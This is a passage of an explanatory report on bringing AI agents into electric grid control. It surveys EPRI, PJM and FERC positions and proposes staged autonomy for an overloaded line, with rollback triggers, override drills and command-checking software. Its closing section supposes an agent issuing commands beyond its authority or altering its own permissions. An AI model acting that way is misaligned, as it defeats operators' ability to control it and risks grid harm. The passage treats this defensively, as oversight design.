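Another award went to EPRI for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution. Like nearly all the Genesis awards, it covers only a first phase, so it doesn't permit EPRI to run anything. Distribution is a sensible place to try agents because some switching software there already acts by itself, NERC's standards mostly don't apply, and a switching error usually affects a neighborhood rather than a region. When a state commission approved the cost of an agent, it could attach conditions, such as a cap on how many customers one command may affect.

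An agent's success on distribution lines would be weak evidence of how it would perform on transmission lines, where relieving one line changes the flow on many others. Local equipment can also have a large combined capacity. An agent that controlled 300,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each in one interconnection would reach 1,500 megawatts, the threshold at which its control center becomes medium impact.

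### Where the institutions stand

PJM has publicly ruled out autonomy for now. Its chief strategy officer wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever (Khan, 2026). He wants AI to improve forecasts, plan repairs and help train operators, and PJM already uses a Google tool to check applications from new power plants, but these uses are all advisory or administrative. Khan was describing PJM's intentions and didn't argue that an agent would be unsafe or unlawful.

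EPRI is working on how utilities might judge AI before using it. Its SAFERai.power initiative, as T&D World reports, will produce three things:

- a framework of risks, ways AI can fail, levels of autonomy and safeguards
- templates in which both suppliers and utilities document the risks of a system
- an open-source toolkit for assessing different uses

The founding members include NERC, PJM and many large utilities, as well as Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products. Common templates could save a reliability coordinator from comparing test results that ten utilities have each organized differently. The autonomy levels could be especially useful if they distinguished human approval from human supervision. But membership doesn't commit NERC to accepting the results, and a completed template would not be a defense against a violation.

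FERC's most recent large meeting on reliability was mainly about AI as an electricity customer. FERC (2026) held the conference on October 21 to discuss the grid's reliability and security, and invited written comments afterwards. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) describes discussions of data centers' demand and their behavior during disturbances, but none of AI operating the grid. Participants also discussed having data centers postpone some computing when power is short, which would give grid operators more flexible demand without giving an AI agent control over transmission lines.

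The wider industry's opinion is harder to judge. NERC surveyed the industry about AI in 2024, but the survey had only 47 respondents, and agents have improved so much since then that the answers are mostly outdated. The National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), a workshop in late October, covered AI agents among other subjects, so the discussion has at least moved beyond a few specialists in the CIP standards.

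### A staged permission for the overloaded line

A utility could combine several of these routes by giving an agent more authority only as evidence accumulates. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes advice that companies and other groups sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They most often recommended combining narrow permissions, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. They also thought human oversight should depend on the agent's autonomy. Some of the companies sell such controls, but the advice is sensible for a grid too.

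The following plan is for the hypothetical line, which is carrying 1,120 megawatts against a normal rating of 1,000. The utility has 20 minutes to relieve it by shifting 200 megawatts from plant A to plant B. The thresholds are illustrative and based on a control room that sees five overloads a day on this and similar lines. The reliability coordinator, which has less at stake than the utility, would approve each move to a higher stage.

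| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up | What would move it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Solve recorded and simulated overloads | 300 varied cases with no harmful proposal, each answered within two minutes, and results at least as good as an ordinary dispatch program's | Nothing, since this is the lowest stage |
| Live recommendations without effect | Read live data and record proposals that operators can't see | 300 live overloads with no harmful proposal | A harmful proposal or a new model |
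| Human approval | Propose a shift of up to 200 megawatts, which software carries out after a click | A year with no harmful proposal, a checking program that blocks 3,000 harmful test commands, and successful override drills | A harmful proposal, a new model, or operators who accept planted errors in a simulator |
| Reversible actions within limits | Shift up to 50 megawatts alone and ask about the rest | Another year without harm, and a study of the worst 200-megawatt shift | A harmful action, a failed override or a gap in the log |
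| Wider authority | Shift up to 200 megawatts alone, then do the same on other lines | New tests for each line | Any of the above, or a change to the grid that makes the studies out of date |

Offline replay needs no new permission, although the utility must protect any sensitive information in the recordings.

For the live recommendations, the utility would send data to the agent through a one-way link and hide the agent's answers from the control room. The recommendations would then have no effect on the grid, so the fifteen-minute test probably wouldn't cover the agent until dispatchers began consulting it. Collecting 300 overloads would take 60 days. If the overloads were independent and the agent proposed nothing harmful in any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful proposals would be about 1 in 100. With one harmful proposal, reaching the same bound would take about 474 overloads,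 or 95 days. A new model would restart the count.

Human approval should last a full year because 60 days in spring provide little evidence of how the agent would perform in a heat wave. At five overloads a day, a year without an error would provide 1,825 cases and lower the upper bound on the error rate to about 1 in 600. The utility should also study what happened when operators refused small shifts. If their refusals had often prevented harm, it should keep requiring approval even if the agent's overall record was good. The drawback is that the utility would have to keep the same model all year while its supplier released better ones.

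The CIP standards would apply fully by this stage, which for now favors running a fixed model on the utility's own servers. In the next step, the agent would shift small amounts of generation between the utility's own plants while a certified operator supervises. The operating standards wouldn't clearly prohibit this.

Even a little independent authority could help. The agent could start shifting 50 megawatts immediately, which would take two minutes and lower the line's loading by 50 × 0.6 = 30 megawatts, to 1,090. Shifting the remaining 150 megawatts would take six minutes, so the operator could approve that step as late as minute 14 instead of minute 12. If the first shift turned out to be a mistake, the operator could reverse it in another two minutes.

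An agent's authority should expand one type of action at a time. A good record of shifting generation shouldn't qualify it to shed load, because thousands of successful shifts provide little evidence about when it would decide to cut off customers. If many utilities reached this stage, NERC would have good reason to write a standard for it, including a regional limit on agents that use the same model.

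Moving an agent back to an earlier stage has to be easy. The utility should agree beforehand on which events require this and have separate software withdraw the agent's authority when one occurs, so that nobody has to debate the decision during a storm. If the checking program blocked a harmful proposal, moving the agent back one stage may be enough. If the agent sent a command outside its authority or tried to change its own permissions, the utility should disable its account and return it to offline replay. Operators would then have to handle all five overloads a day themselves, possibly in the busiest week of the summer, so the utility would need enough operators on each shift who had kept in practice.
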